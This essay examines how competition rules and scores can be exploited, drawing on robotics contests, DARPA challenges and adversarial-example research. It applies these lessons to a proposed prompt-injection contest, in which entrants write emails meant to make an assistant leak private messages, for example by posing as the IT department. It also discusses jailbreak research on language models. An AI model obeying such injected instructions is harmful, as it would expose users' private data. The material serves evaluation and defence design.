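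Hind and colleagues worry that this arrangement encourages very small improvements. In the contest to find objects in three dimensions, the winning score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.7711 in 2020 to 0.7764 in 2021 and 0.7914 in 2022, when second place was only 0.0018 behind. Organisers of an earlier image-recognition contest had warned that the surest way to win was to improve slightly on last year's winner, and that new methods could disappear before they matured.

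The figures are somewhat more encouraging than they look. By November 2022, a later entry had reached 0.8132, so in under three years researchers had closed nearly a fifth of the gap between the first winner and a perfect score. Hind and colleagues worked from public documents and did not interview entrants, so they could not establish what entrants would otherwise have studied. Many entrants were students who could never have collected such data themselves. The more serious limitation is that the task left out driving. Waymo's entrants had to label recordings well, not get a car to the finish as DARPA's had to, and only Waymo could find out whether better labels made its cars safer.

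AI developers are in a similar position when they invite outsiders to test a model, because they control access to it. But an independent panel could choose the questions, even if the developer supplies the model.

### The rules of adversarial-example research

Machine-learning research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong, shows how a convenient task can take over a field concerned with security. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a program mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. To study this systematically, the field needed a definition of "slightly", and a common choice was to limit how much each pixel could change.

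Suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses of 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker may change each by at most 8. The attacker may change them to 108, 142 and 205, but not to 100, 150 and 209, because the third pixel would change by 9. In symbols, the attacker starts with an image *x* and its correct label *y*, and looks for the change *δ* that makes the model's error *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) as large as possible while keeping |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*, where *ε* is 8 in this example. Researchers usually report the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

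The rule was easy to apply, and dozens of papers proposed defences under it or a close variant, many with the stated aim of making AI systems more secure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product where an attacker would need the change to be invisible, and found no convincing example. A popular example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a driverless car, but someone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind. An attacker could also submit unaltered photographs until the model got one wrong. Many defences made this easier because they increased the error rate on ordinary images.

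The limit on how much each pixel could change did not even measure visibility well. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge, which far exceeds the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within the rules, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, but by any amount, the defence failed on every image, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated it, after a median of six tries. Its designers had built it only for small changes, but a real attacker has no reason to stick to those.

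Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to establish the rule, co-wrote the critics' paper. It explains that he and his earlier colleagues had intended a toy problem that would be easy to score. They hoped that solutions would also work on harder problems, but so far the solutions had not done so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a different justification. A program that beats people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing after changes that would not fool a person, so the 2019 paper treats resistance to such changes as a measure of progress apart from security.

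The simple rule also made it possible to disprove claims about defences. By 2018, other researchers had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. If the goal had been to "make the model secure", the inventors could have argued about what counted as an attack. But this did not persuade the practitioners who were supposed to use the defences. *Ares* (2022) still described the usual threat as "unmotivating" to them.

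Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Position* that, after a decade of work, even the small-change problem was still largely unsolved, and that researchers had meanwhile moved on to language models, where progress is harder to define and measure. With images, a limit can be set on how much an attacker changes the original picture, but a jailbreak has no such starting point, because bomb-making instructions are harmful whatever someone typed to get them. Attackers can write anything, and in some studies they can also retrain the model. Someone then has to judge whether the answer was really harmful, and the developer may change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

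Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding return to narrow, well-defined problems, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a model that resists every 20-word prefix may still be jailbroken during a long conversation. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who can't solve the narrow problem have little hope of solving the broad one. That is a good reason to run a contest on the narrow problem, but winning it would not show that a model is secure.

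### Settling a safety task

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system will read. In the draft task for an imagined contest on it, entrants try to make an email assistant forward a private message to a stranger. They may write one incoming email of up to 500 words and can't change anything else.

This task represents a real failure, because anyone can send an email and a leaked message can do obvious harm. It is also easy to score, since the message either went out or didn't. The organiser should still ask whether a thief would use this method. If phoning the user and asking for the message is much easier, better scores will not protect many people. The 500-word limit also needs a reason. If it exists only to make entries comparable, the organiser should say so and run a second round without it.

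The draft will mostly attract people who are good at writing deceptive text. It offers little to engineers who might prevent the leak by making the assistant ask permission before it writes to a new address. If the organiser wants their work, it also needs to offer a prize for defences and check that the assistant can still send ordinary email.

The task will leave much unstudied. An assistant that no entrant could fool might still leak messages by accident, or be vulnerable to an attack spread over several emails. The organiser should list such gaps in the announcement, before a sponsor has a good score to advertise. The organiser should also decide in advance who can change the task and how often. AAAI's wholesale changes made progress hard to see, but if a task never changes, teams may keep polishing the same solution. One compromise is to keep part of the task fixed for several years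 and replace the rest annually, so that researchers can compare results on the fixed part and still face new problems.

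## Writing rules and scores that are hard to exploit

Anderson and colleagues recall that one of them had to repaint the centre lines of a RoboCup soccer field at two in the morning in 1999. A team had shown that the lines were 2 mm wider than the rules specified and claimed that its vision system couldn't compensate.

The team had a point under the rules, but a robot that fails because of an extra 2 mm of paint is of little use outside the competition. Organisers write exact rules to be fair, but entrants can then design their machines around every exact figure. Entrants in robotics competitions have raised their scores this way using several methods, most of which could also appear in an AI safety competition.

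### Hardware in place of intelligence

RoboCup's small-size league is for small wheeled robots tracked by cameras above the field. By 2011, according to Anderson and colleagues, a team's results depended much more on fast drives and special devices than on intelligent play. A chip-kicker let a robot shoot at great speed from anywhere on the field. A dribble bar brushed the ball from above so that it moved with the robot in any direction, which is close to picking it up. Some teams developed special rubber mixtures to improve acceleration.

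All of this was legal and easier to develop than good AI. It also has no equivalent in human soccer, so it is hard to see how it brings a team of humanoids closer to beating the World Cup holders.

Whether it was exploitation depends on what the league was supposed to test. Behnke listed drives and ball-handling devices among the main research topics of the wheeled leagues, alongside perception and basic soccer skills. The kickers didn't stop teams from working on tactics either. B-Human's champion humanoids now use team-play methods that come partly from the small-robot league. But when a league is meant to test construction, perception and tactics together, it is hard to tell from the score which of them won the match.

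One solution is to give every team the same machine, as RoboCup did in its Four-Legged League with Sony's Aibo robot dog. Behnke observed that teams concentrated on perception and behaviour because they could not change the hardware. Shared hardware also lets one team build on another's software. The drawback is that the competition depends on a single product. RoboCup kept using Aibos long after Sony had stopped making them, partly because the public found them cute, according to Anderson and colleagues.

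### Several scores for one victim

In RoboCup's rescue league, robots search an arena for simulated disaster victims. The 2005 scoring let a team multiply its points by detecting the same victim with different kinds of sensor. Once an operator had spotted a victim through the robot's camera and reported the location, they could use the robot's heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors to flag the same victim again without any more searching. A team could therefore improve its score by buying another sensor.

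Suppose that a robot earns ten points per victim for each kind of sensor that detects them. A robot that finds three victims with four kinds of sensor gets 120 points, while a robot that finds ten victims with only a camera gets 100. Most rescue crews would prefer the robot that found ten people.

The extra sensors have some value because heat or carbon dioxide can show that a motionless person is alive. But the organisers should not have given as many points for confirming a victim as for finding one. If they had awarded ten points for each victim and one for each additional sensor reading, the robot with four sensors would have scored 39 and the one with a camera would still have scored 100.

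### Carnegie Mellon's route editors

In the *Rules* for its first desert race, issued in February 2003, DARPA promised teams the route two hours before the start. In 2005 the route was a computer file of 2,935 GPS points, one every 237 feet on average, which also gave speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Many teams copied the file onto their vehicles unchanged, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*.

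Carnegie Mellon had 21 people waiting to receive the course in a mobile office near the start: 13 route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist. Within minutes, their software was laying it over 1.8 terabytes of satellite and aerial photographs, elevation models and laser scans of desert roads. The team had driven nearly 3,000 miles in the Mojave to collect the scans.

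The software drew a first route for each of the team's two vehicles, H1ghlander and Sandstorm, rounding off the corners and calculating a safe speed for each curve. It then cut the route into segments, and a manager gave one to each editor. The editors reshaped tight turns the way a race driver would take them and moved the path away from cliff edges. They marked gates, washouts and underpasses as "slow" and paved roads and dry lake beds as "warp speed". Managers kept reassigning the segments until at least four people had reviewed each one. Meanwhile, the team leader, William Whittaker, studied the projected speeds and set target finishing times of 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 hours for Sandstorm. The software adjusted the speeds to match.

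This could add up to 42 hours of human work for a drive of about seven hours. None of that work counted towards a team's time, because DARPA started the clock only when the vehicle set off. Stanford prepared its route without human editors. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that added points in the bends, shifted them to make the path smoother, fitted a curve through them and set a speed for each. The program took about 20 seconds on a laptop to process the whole course.

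Carnegie Mellon was arguably just well prepared. DARPA had published the two-hour window more than two years earlier, and it let teams use any unclassified map. The team had also disclosed the tactic in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, its report on the 2004 race, which describes a group of human experts who helped plan that route. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) defended the practice in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* by comparing it with how good human drivers use what they know of a course to slow down for rough ground. Robots could not yet do this without preplanning. An army sending a driverless convoy across a desert would presumably use maps and planners too.

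The argument against allowing this preparation is that DARPA wanted vehicles that could drive at high speed over unfamiliar terrain, and much of that unfamiliarity is gone once four people have checked every stretch of the route against detailed images. A vehicle that needs a staff of 21 before each trip is also much less useful than one that needs a laptop for 20 seconds, but the race results could not show that difference.

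Human planning helped every team to some extent, though. Thrun and colleagues note that DARPA's file gave the approximate route, so the race was mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed. Team Overbot's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) claimed that one of the better teams in 2004 had privately admitted that it did little more than follow the middle of the corridor as precisely as possible.

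It is not clear how much the editing helped. Team Overbot, a rival, called manual preplanning "not greatly helpful" because Carnegie Mellon's vehicle had crashed three times in eight miles in 2004. In 2005 both Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished, but Stanford won by about 11 minutes, and H1ghlander missed its ordered time by at least 45 minutes. A slow run could have many causes, so this does not show that the editing was useless. Stanford's advantage is easier to explain. Its car used a camera to spot smooth road beyond the range of its lasers, so it could speed up when it was safe to do so. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera the car would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to Sandstorm. Software on the vehicle could therefore make up for the lack of human editors.

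The route editing looks more like good engineering than exploitation. The vehicles still had to do most of what the race was meant to test, and they did it well. But the rules did not separate a vehicle's ability from its staff's, and DARPA later tightened them. For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA released a map of the roads two days ahead, but told each team which checkpoints to visit, and in what order, only five minutes before launch. Teams could still study the map, but five minutes was too short for even 13 editors to do much work on the mission.

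Besides limiting time, the rules for DARPA's Subterranean Challenge set the same limit on human help for every team. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) allowed one supervisor per team to see what the robots had found and send them commands. Up to four others could change batteries, make repairs and modify software, but they could not look at maps or anything else the robots had recorded on the course.

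### Rules that teams have invested in

Loopholes can last for years after everyone has noticed them. Teams have a lot of influence over the rules of RoboCup and FIRA, an older robot soccer organisation. Anderson and colleagues argue that a team that has spent years on a specialised device will want it to stay useful. They predicted that the small-size league would probably never remove its kickers and dribble bars, partly for this reason and partly because they made games fast and exciting to watch.

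They saw the same problem in the rescue league. Most teams steered their robots by remote control, so a rule that rewarded autonomy would have helped hardly any of them, and rule changes tended not to encourage it. The league eventually changed and now gives a tenfold reward for autonomous driving.

Behnke was more optimistic. He argued that competitions can be ideal benchmarks if organisers design them well and make the rules harder as the robots improve, as RoboCup does. Soccer also gets harder every year without rule changes because the opponents improve. He cited Team Osaka being named best humanoid team three times in a row as evidence that the results are meaningful despite the luck in soccer.

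That record shows that the competition measured something consistently, but not that it measured the ability the organisers cared about. A team with the best kicking device might also win three years in a row.

Like Behnke, Anderson and colleagues value competitions that grow more difficult, and they wrote their critique to improve them. But they worry more about consultation. Behnke wanted organisers and participants to consult each other intensively, because a hopelessly hard task attracts nobody. That is good advice, but consultation also gives teams a chance to protect what they have already built.

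Making a task harder does not necessarily make it test more general skills. When the rescue league replaced the flat floor of its simplest arena with angled panels, it encouraged teams to prepare for those exact angles, whereas Anderson and colleagues would have preferred work on crossing rough ground in general. A harder rule helps when it makes a specialised trick fail but a more general ability still works.

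FIRA's humanoid competition, HuroCup, discouraged specialised sensors by changing its obstacle run, in which a robot has to cross three metres of floor without touching anything. In 2004 about half the teams detected the obstacles with infrared distance sensors. The organisers thought such specialised hardware should be illegal, but before banning it they added holes, which a robot must not step into, and gates, which it may crawl through. Infrared sensors could not easily detect either, so fewer teams used them. When the organisers banned the sensors for 2009, few teams complained.

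An immediate ban would have saved up to five years but angered half the field. The slower method also tested whether the organisers were right about the sensors. If infrared had coped well with holes and gates, it would have been a better general solution than they thought.

### Adding up scores from different events

FIRA first planned HuroCup, which began in 2002, as a soccer competition. According to Anderson and colleagues, who helped to run it, teams quickly learned to walk and kick on a flat hardwood floor. The main problems left were locating the robot and everything around it, which researchers could study just as well with wheeled robots.

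The organisers therefore chose a range of events. By 2009 there were eight: a sprint, the obstacle run, penalty kicks, carrying weights over uneven ground, weightlifting, basketball, a climbing wall and a marathon of 42.195 metres. The same robot had to compete in all eight without human help, and the organisers added up its scores.

A device that helps in one event can then lose the robot points in others. Suppose a special throwing motor gains a robot five points in basketball, but its weight loses it two points each in the sprint, the marathon and weightlifting. The robot ends up a point worse off, so the team leaves the motor out. The organisers don't have to ban it, or even think of it in advance.

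Anderson and colleagues report that teams rarely tried special throwing motors and that HuroCup robots kept their basic design of two legs, two arms and a camera. This is encouraging, but Anderson and colleagues were assessing their own competition, and nobody ran the same events with separate prizes for comparison.

Adding up scores also has a weakness, because a robot can fail some events completely and still win. If there are eight events worth ten points each, a robot with full marks in five and none in the other three gets 50. A robot that earns six points in every event gets 48 and loses, although it is more versatile. An organiser who wants versatility should also require a minimum score in each event.

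HuroCup's rules are also deliberately loose about measurements and colours. A team that doesn't know exactly how wide a line will be has to build a vision system that can handle different widths, and it has no grounds for demanding that the organisers repaint the line.

### Limiting guesses in the Subterranean Challenge

In September 2021, eight teams sent robots into a course inside a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. The course combined tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves. For the deciding run, DARPA hid 40 objects of ten types, including backpacks, mobile phones, dummies of survivors and a source of gas, and gave each team an hour to find them.

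To score, a team had to send DARPA's computer an object's type and three-dimensional position. DARPA gave one point if the type was right and the position was within five metres of the true one, and nothing otherwise. A team learned within about a second whether it had scored and could try again after a miss, but it had only 45 reports for the whole run. Reports of objects the team had already found earned nothing and still counted towards the 45, which closed the loophole in the 2005 rescue scoring.

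Without a limit on reports, a team could have scored without detecting anything. A square measuring 10 metres along the diagonal covers 50 square metres, and every point in it lies within five metres of its centre. A flat chamber of 1,000 square metres contains about 20 of these squares. By reporting all ten types of object at the centre of each, a team could score every object on the chamber's floor with 200 reports. DARPA also warned that it might reject reports from places a team's robots had not explored, which would stop the crudest version of this strategy.

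A team can benefit from unlimited guesses without cheating. Suppose its software produces 200 candidate reports, of which 15% are right, and each correct report is for a different object. Without a limit, the team sends them all and scores 200 × 0.15 = 30 points. If it can send only 45 and chooses them at random, it can expect 45 × 0.15 = 6.75 points.

The winners of the real event scored 23, so unlimited guessing would have let this rather poor detector beat every team in the final. With the limit, the team has to work out which candidates to trust. If it can pick 45 and 60% of them are right, it scores 27. This skill is worth rewarding because a rescue crew with 200 reports, 170 of them wrong, would lose a lot of time checking them.

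CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 each found 23 of the 40 objects. Each could send at most 45 reports, so at least 51% of each team's reports were right. DARPA's *Subterranean Challenge* (2021) says that CSIRO Data61 tied the score just before time ran out. CERBERUS won the $2 million because it had scored its last point earlier in its own run. MARBLE came third with 18.

The limit still left some room for gambling, because a wrong report carried no penalty until a team ran out. A team with 23 points and 15 reports left in the final minute would lose nothing by guessing. An organiser can discourage this by subtracting points for errors, as Amazon did when robots picked the wrong product. If a correct report earns one point and a wrong one loses *c*, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth making only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is a quarter of a point, the threshold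 is 20%, so a team would lose points on average by sending reports that are right only 15% of the time.

But a penalty can also discourage a team from reporting a possible survivor. Before choosing *c*, an organiser needs some idea of how serious a missed survivor is compared with a false alarm. Giving teams a fixed number of reports avoids the need for this comparison.

The score did not measure everything DARPA wanted. DARPA's main goal was to map, navigate and search underground spaces, and it placed the objects so that a team would have to cover the course quickly to find most of them. Yet the team led by Carnegie Mellon University explored more of the course than any other and came fourth, with 17 points. That result is fair if the purpose is to find people, but a rescue crew that mainly needs a map might have preferred the fourth-placed team's robots.

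### Rules for the email contest

The imagined contest in which entrants try to make an email assistant leak a private message would need similar protection. These rules are drawn by analogy from robotics, which is different enough from AI safety that an organiser should try them in a small round first.

An entrant might discover that the assistant obeys any email that claims to come from the IT department, and then submit fifty versions of that attack. The organiser should pay once for each weakness, as DARPA paid once for each object. Two attacks could count as the same weakness if a single fix would stop both. Someone independent of the assistant's developer should make that judgement, because a developer looks better if two weaknesses count as one. The organiser should also publish a few examples of attacks that count as the same weakness before anyone enters.

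For the defence prize, the equivalent of a dribble bar is a filter that blocks every email containing the word "forward". It would stop many attacks without making the assistant any better at recognising them. As in HuroCup, the remedy is to score the same entry on different tasks, such as several styles of attack, ordinary requests to forward a message, and long threads with instructions from several people. Each entry should have to reach a minimum score on every task, so that an assistant that no longer sends email can't win on perfect security. Giving every team the same underlying model and computing budget would also stop the richest team from winning by buying a better model or more computing power.

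If the organiser holds a round for programs that find attacks automatically, a team could enter a mediocre program and have 20 people improve its output by hand, much as Carnegie Mellon's editors improved their route. To test the program alone, the organiser should make teams hand it over before revealing which assistant it will attack, then run it without them. If human help is acceptable, as it often would be in practice, the organiser can limit the number of people and hours and make teams report both.

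A limit on warnings makes sense for a defence that alerts users to suspicious emails. If it can raise only 45 warnings in a test of several thousand messages, it has to be selective, and people are more likely to read them. The organiser should let attackers keep trying, because a real thief can send as many emails as the mail system lets through. It should record how many attempts each success took, and it can still limit how many successes an entrant submits to a human judge.

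The rules should have an expiry date from the start, perhaps after two rounds, so that nobody builds a business or research programme on the assumption that they will last. Entrants should be able to propose changes, since they will know the loopholes best, but the people who decide on those changes should have no entry or model in the contest.

Entrants will find loopholes that even a careful organiser missed. DARPA reserved the right to disqualify teams for violating the intent of its rules as well as the wording, and gave teams 30 minutes after a run to dispute a score with a chief judge. A security contest can't rely so heavily on intent, because it invites entrants to make a system do what its designers did not intend. Its rules should name what is off limits, including the scoring system and other entrants' accounts, and let the judge decide cases the rules don't cover.

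Before the launch, the organiser should pay a few people to get the highest score they can with a useless entry. One might submit a defence that deletes all incoming mail, and another might send the same attack fifty times in different words. If either scores well, the organiser can still change the rules before any team has prepared for them.

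## Testing in conditions the entrants do not control

DARPA kept the route of its 2005 desert race secret until two hours before the start. In its Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015, it told teams enough about the tasks to build copies of the course at home. But DARPA still controlled the site, the tools and the radio link, and most of the humanoid robots fell over.

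### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA started the Robotics Challenge after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, to get robots that could respond where it was too dangerous to send people. NIST turned eight basic tasks from the accident response into standard tests for a trial in December 2013. The conditions were fairly easy. According to Silicon Valley Robotics' *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, the 16 teams had half an hour for each task and could reset their robots between tasks. The robots drew power from a cable and stayed in constant contact with their operators. Even so, three teams scored nothing, and only three earned more than half the points.

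DARPA held the final in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, and put eight tasks into a single one-hour run. A robot had to drive a small vehicle, climb out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut into a wall with a power tool, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. The robots carried their own batteries, had no safety line, and worked with a degraded radio link for much of the course. Each task was worth one point. Teams had one run each day, the better run counted, and time broke ties.

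Three of the 23 teams scored all eight points. Team KAIST of South Korea won $2 million with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The runner-up, IHMC Robotics of Florida, won $1 million with a time of 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Science News. Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015) reports that Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue won $500,000 for third place, and Asia Research News puts its time at 55 minutes and 15 seconds. KAIST's robot could walk on two legs or kneel and roll on wheels built into its knees. IEEE Spectrum describes kneeling as a stable position for moving around.

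Ten teams each earned more than half the available points, so the field had clearly improved in 18 months despite the harder conditions. A few of those points were accidental. Silicon Valley Robotics noted that some robots earned a point when they fell from the car or the doorway and landed past the task's finish line.

Counting only the better run also favoured robots that worked some of the time. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of completing each task, and the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing all eight in one run is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Its chance of doing so at least once in two runs is 68%. Its chance of doing so both times, which would matter more to a rescue crew, is only 19%.

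Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe in *No Falls, No Resets* how their joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU) planned for reliability. The team went slowly and used almost the whole hour, ending its first run about 30 seconds before the limit. Over the two days it scored 14 of 16 possible points, and it was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or physical help from a person. It still finished outside the top six. An organiser who wanted reliability could have ranked teams by their worse run or subtracted points each time a person had to help a robot.

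### Why robots that worked at home failed on site

Videos of falling robots became the best-known result of the contest. IEEE Spectrum's compilation had 1.4 million views within a month. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues investigated the causes of the falls in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by asking the teams to report their own errors and comparing the reports with video of the runs.

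Small differences between practice and the competition caused trouble for several teams. KAIST, the eventual winner, had problems because the drill bit DARPA supplied was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, had difficulty with changes in friction. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had been stable throughout its tests, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

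A team's copy of a competition course includes only the features the team thought to reproduce. KAIST presumably did not realise that its robot depended on the drill bit's length. The same problem had arisen in an earlier DARPA project on walking robots. According to Atkeson and colleagues, behaviours that worked perfectly in the laboratory often failed on a supposedly identical setup at DARPA's test site.

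More testing at home would not necessarily have helped. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had all tested extensively in simulation and on replicas, and all three still had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance in the final. One of IHMC's bugs contributed to a fall on the stairs on the first day, although the team had taken particular care to follow good engineering practice. Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulation would have helped much. They suggested that robots might need far more testing in varied real places, as carmakers do with cars, but acknowledged this would be hugely expensive.

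Operators made many of the mistakes, and each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Tartan Rescue's operators had tried to finish quickly and WPI-CMU's had not, so Atkeson and colleagues looked at whether robots fell because they moved too fast. They found no evidence that speed itself had made any robot lose its balance, but the hurry seems to have affected the operators. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that better training and better controls for operators would be the cheapest way to improve the robots' performance.

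This evidence is limited because the reports were voluntary and each team was explaining its own failures. Atkeson and colleagues were also competitors with a strategy to defend, and they were trying to settle a dispute with Tartan Rescue, the other Carnegie Mellon team, about the value of going slowly. But they had little reason to invent the leading teams' operator errors, and the reports were far more informative than the videos or the final scores.

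WPI-CMU's software showed one way to prepare for surprises that nobody can list in advance. It estimated the outside forces on the robot and calculated whether they were about to push it over. If so, it froze the robot and left the operator to fix the problem. On the second day, one of the robot's forearms failed as it began to cut, which wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the movement before the robot fell, and the operator got it going again. The robot lost the point but continued the course.

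Even the successful robots were far from ready for disaster work. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among the robots whose teams tried every task, only WPI-CMU's robot and CHIMP would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, if nobody could have rescued them. CHIMP fell but could get up again, which none of the two-legged robots managed. They added that none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima.

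### Human help over a slow radio link

DARPA degraded communications partly to encourage autonomy, but it also guaranteed a slow connection that always let operators send the robot commands. The connection ran at 9,600 baud, or about 1,200 bytes a second. At that speed, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take 83 seconds to send, which made it hard for operators to see the robot's surroundings. A command that sets 30 joints, at two bytes each, takes only 60 bytes, so they could send 20 every second.

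Teams divided the work between operator and software accordingly. The operator usually marked the valve or the door handle on an image, and the software refined the marked position and planned the movement. The software also kept the robot balanced. For the surprise tasks, WPI-CMU's operators steered the robot directly. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Most had only one plan for each task, because teams already knew the model of the car, the type of valve and the nature of the surprise tasks.

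Under these rules, a team had little reason to replace its operator. Suppose an operator spends ten seconds marking an object, ten times in a run. Software that did this instantly would save 100 seconds, much less than KAIST's winning margin of almost six minutes. That software could take months to develop and might fail in the competition. Atkeson and colleagues thought teams had relied too heavily on their operators and the guaranteed link to make up for weak perception.

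An unplanned loss of communication tested the robots' autonomy more severely than DARPA's planned interruptions did. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost its connection to its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where the rules provided for full communication. The team later regretted not programming the robot to continue alone. Atkeson and colleagues understood that CHIMP had also lost contact while driving that day. It crashed the car, although it could easily have stopped the car by itself.

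An organiser that wants autonomy has to penalise human help or remove it for part of the run. A complete communications blackout for five minutes, at a time the teams didn't know, would probably have changed what they built more than a permanently slow connection did.

### How competitions in 2026 score remote control

NIST designed the tests for the DARPA contest, which it considers the last rigorous comparison of humanoid robots. In April 2026, NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposed replacing it with a compact set of tasks that test whether a robot can move around, handle objects and work in confined spaces. NIST's description does not mention teleoperation.

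A related event does have such a rule. Humanoid Guide's *IEEE Humanoids 2026 puts factory labor at center of agenda*, which relays a report by Tech Times, describes a contest planned for a robotics conference in Santa Clara on 6 to 9 December 2026. The contest is expected to draw 10 to 15 teams. Its scoring will reward autonomy but still give points for remote control. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that NIST is helping to prepare challenges for the same conference, but the available accounts do not show whether this contest uses NIST's proposed benchmark.

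Other recent competitions have reduced scores by a fixed factor when humans help. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, 38 teams entered an event in which robots tidied a living room, folded clothes and did laundry, for up to 300 points. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, reports that any human intervention halved the score for the whole run. In a contest for legged robots at the IROS 2026 conference, crossing a test lane autonomously earned four times as many points as crossing it by remote control, according to Quadruped Robot Challenges' *The IROS 2026 LRC*.

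| Competition | Effect of remote control on the score |
|---|---|
| DARPA Robotics Challenge final, 2015 | None |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, household event, 2026 | Halves the score for the whole run |
| IROS legged-robot contest, 2026 | Each crossing earns a quarter as much |
| IEEE Humanoids contest, planned for December 2026 | Still earns points, though the scoring rewards autonomy |

The household rule strongly discourages late help. A robot that has earned 200 points by itself and then gets stuck would finish with at most 150 if a person stepped in, however well that person completed the rest, so the team would score higher by leaving it stuck. This encourages autonomy, but the organiser never learns whether the robot needed a ten-second correction or would have needed constant supervision. Scoring each task separately, and recording how often and how long a person helped, would give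 a buyer more useful information.

The Beijing organisers also limited what teams could rehearse. During the household event, the robot had to stop its chores at a voice prompt, bring in a parcel and then resume. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) describes a firefighting event at a real fire station, where robots had to identify two hazardous substances that the organisers had placed at random and shut off three valves chosen at random. They then had to find and use a fire extinguisher. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that nine of 12 teams failed to complete the mission within 30 minutes.

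NIST's proposed benchmark would give entrants more control over the conditions. Manufacturers could ask for a copy of the apparatus and run their own tests, or have NIST or another approved site test their robots. NIST would publish combined results, with agreements to protect the companies' identities where needed. These terms may persuade more companies to take part, but those that run their own tests can choose the room, the lighting and perhaps the day.

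Even honest testers may struggle to reproduce one another's conditions. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, describes two laboratories that ran the same five learning methods on pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping tasks and got results that differed by about 20%. If one robot completes 60 tasks in one laboratory and another robot completes 70 in a different one, the difference could come entirely from the laboratories. Comparing robots at a single site avoids this problem, although the scores may not hold elsewhere.

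### Objects the teams have never seen

In Amazon's first contest, in 2015, teams knew every product in advance but not how Amazon would arrange the shelf. They could therefore work out a separate way to grip each product. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, scored 148 of a possible 190 points.

Warehouses constantly get new products, so in 2017 Amazon made about half the items in each run new to the teams, who received them less than an hour beforehand. The winning Australian team photographed each new item a few times and quickly retrained its vision software. In the final, its robot, Cartman, put away 14 of 16 items and then picked all nine that Amazon requested.

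Because preparation time was short, a team needed software that could learn a new object quickly and a gripper that worked on most things. It could no longer spend a week on the best way to hold one particular bottle. The 272 points are not comparable with Berlin's 148, because Amazon had also changed the tasks and the scoring. To measure how much the new items hurt performance, an organiser would have to report success rates on familiar and unfamiliar items separately.

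PAL Robotics' *Mobile Manipulation Track at the 11th RGMC in ICRA 2026* describes a grasping contest that went further. Teams had to handle unfamiliar objects using a two-armed robot supplied on site instead of their own. They could not win with better motors or rely on the quirks of a machine they had used for years. The drawback is that this format tests only software that can run on the supplied robot.

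### Judges at the controls

The operators in the DARPA contest had practised for months. A good score therefore showed what a robot could do when operated by an expert who knew its faults. A fire department would have needed to train such an expert before it could expect the same results.

The Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely operated robots that ended in November 2022, had judges operate the robots. According to *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, each judge had less than an hour of training. The judge sat in a separate room and could communicate with the person beside the robot only through the team's system. A different judge operated the robot on each day of testing, so a team could not tailor its controls to one person.

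Judges scored the robots on ten tasks, worth one point each, and awarded up to five more points for the experience of using them. The German team NimbRo won with all 15 points. The judge using its robot completed the tasks in 5 minutes and 50 seconds, while the runner-up took 10 minutes and 50 seconds.

The time depends on how easy the robot is to operate as well as how fast it moves. A confusing display or an uncomfortable glove would slow down a new operator, but a team's own expert might have stopped noticing it years ago. The design also introduced a new source of luck, since some judges learn faster than others. Having several judges use each robot reduces it, but each additional judge requires another training session and run.

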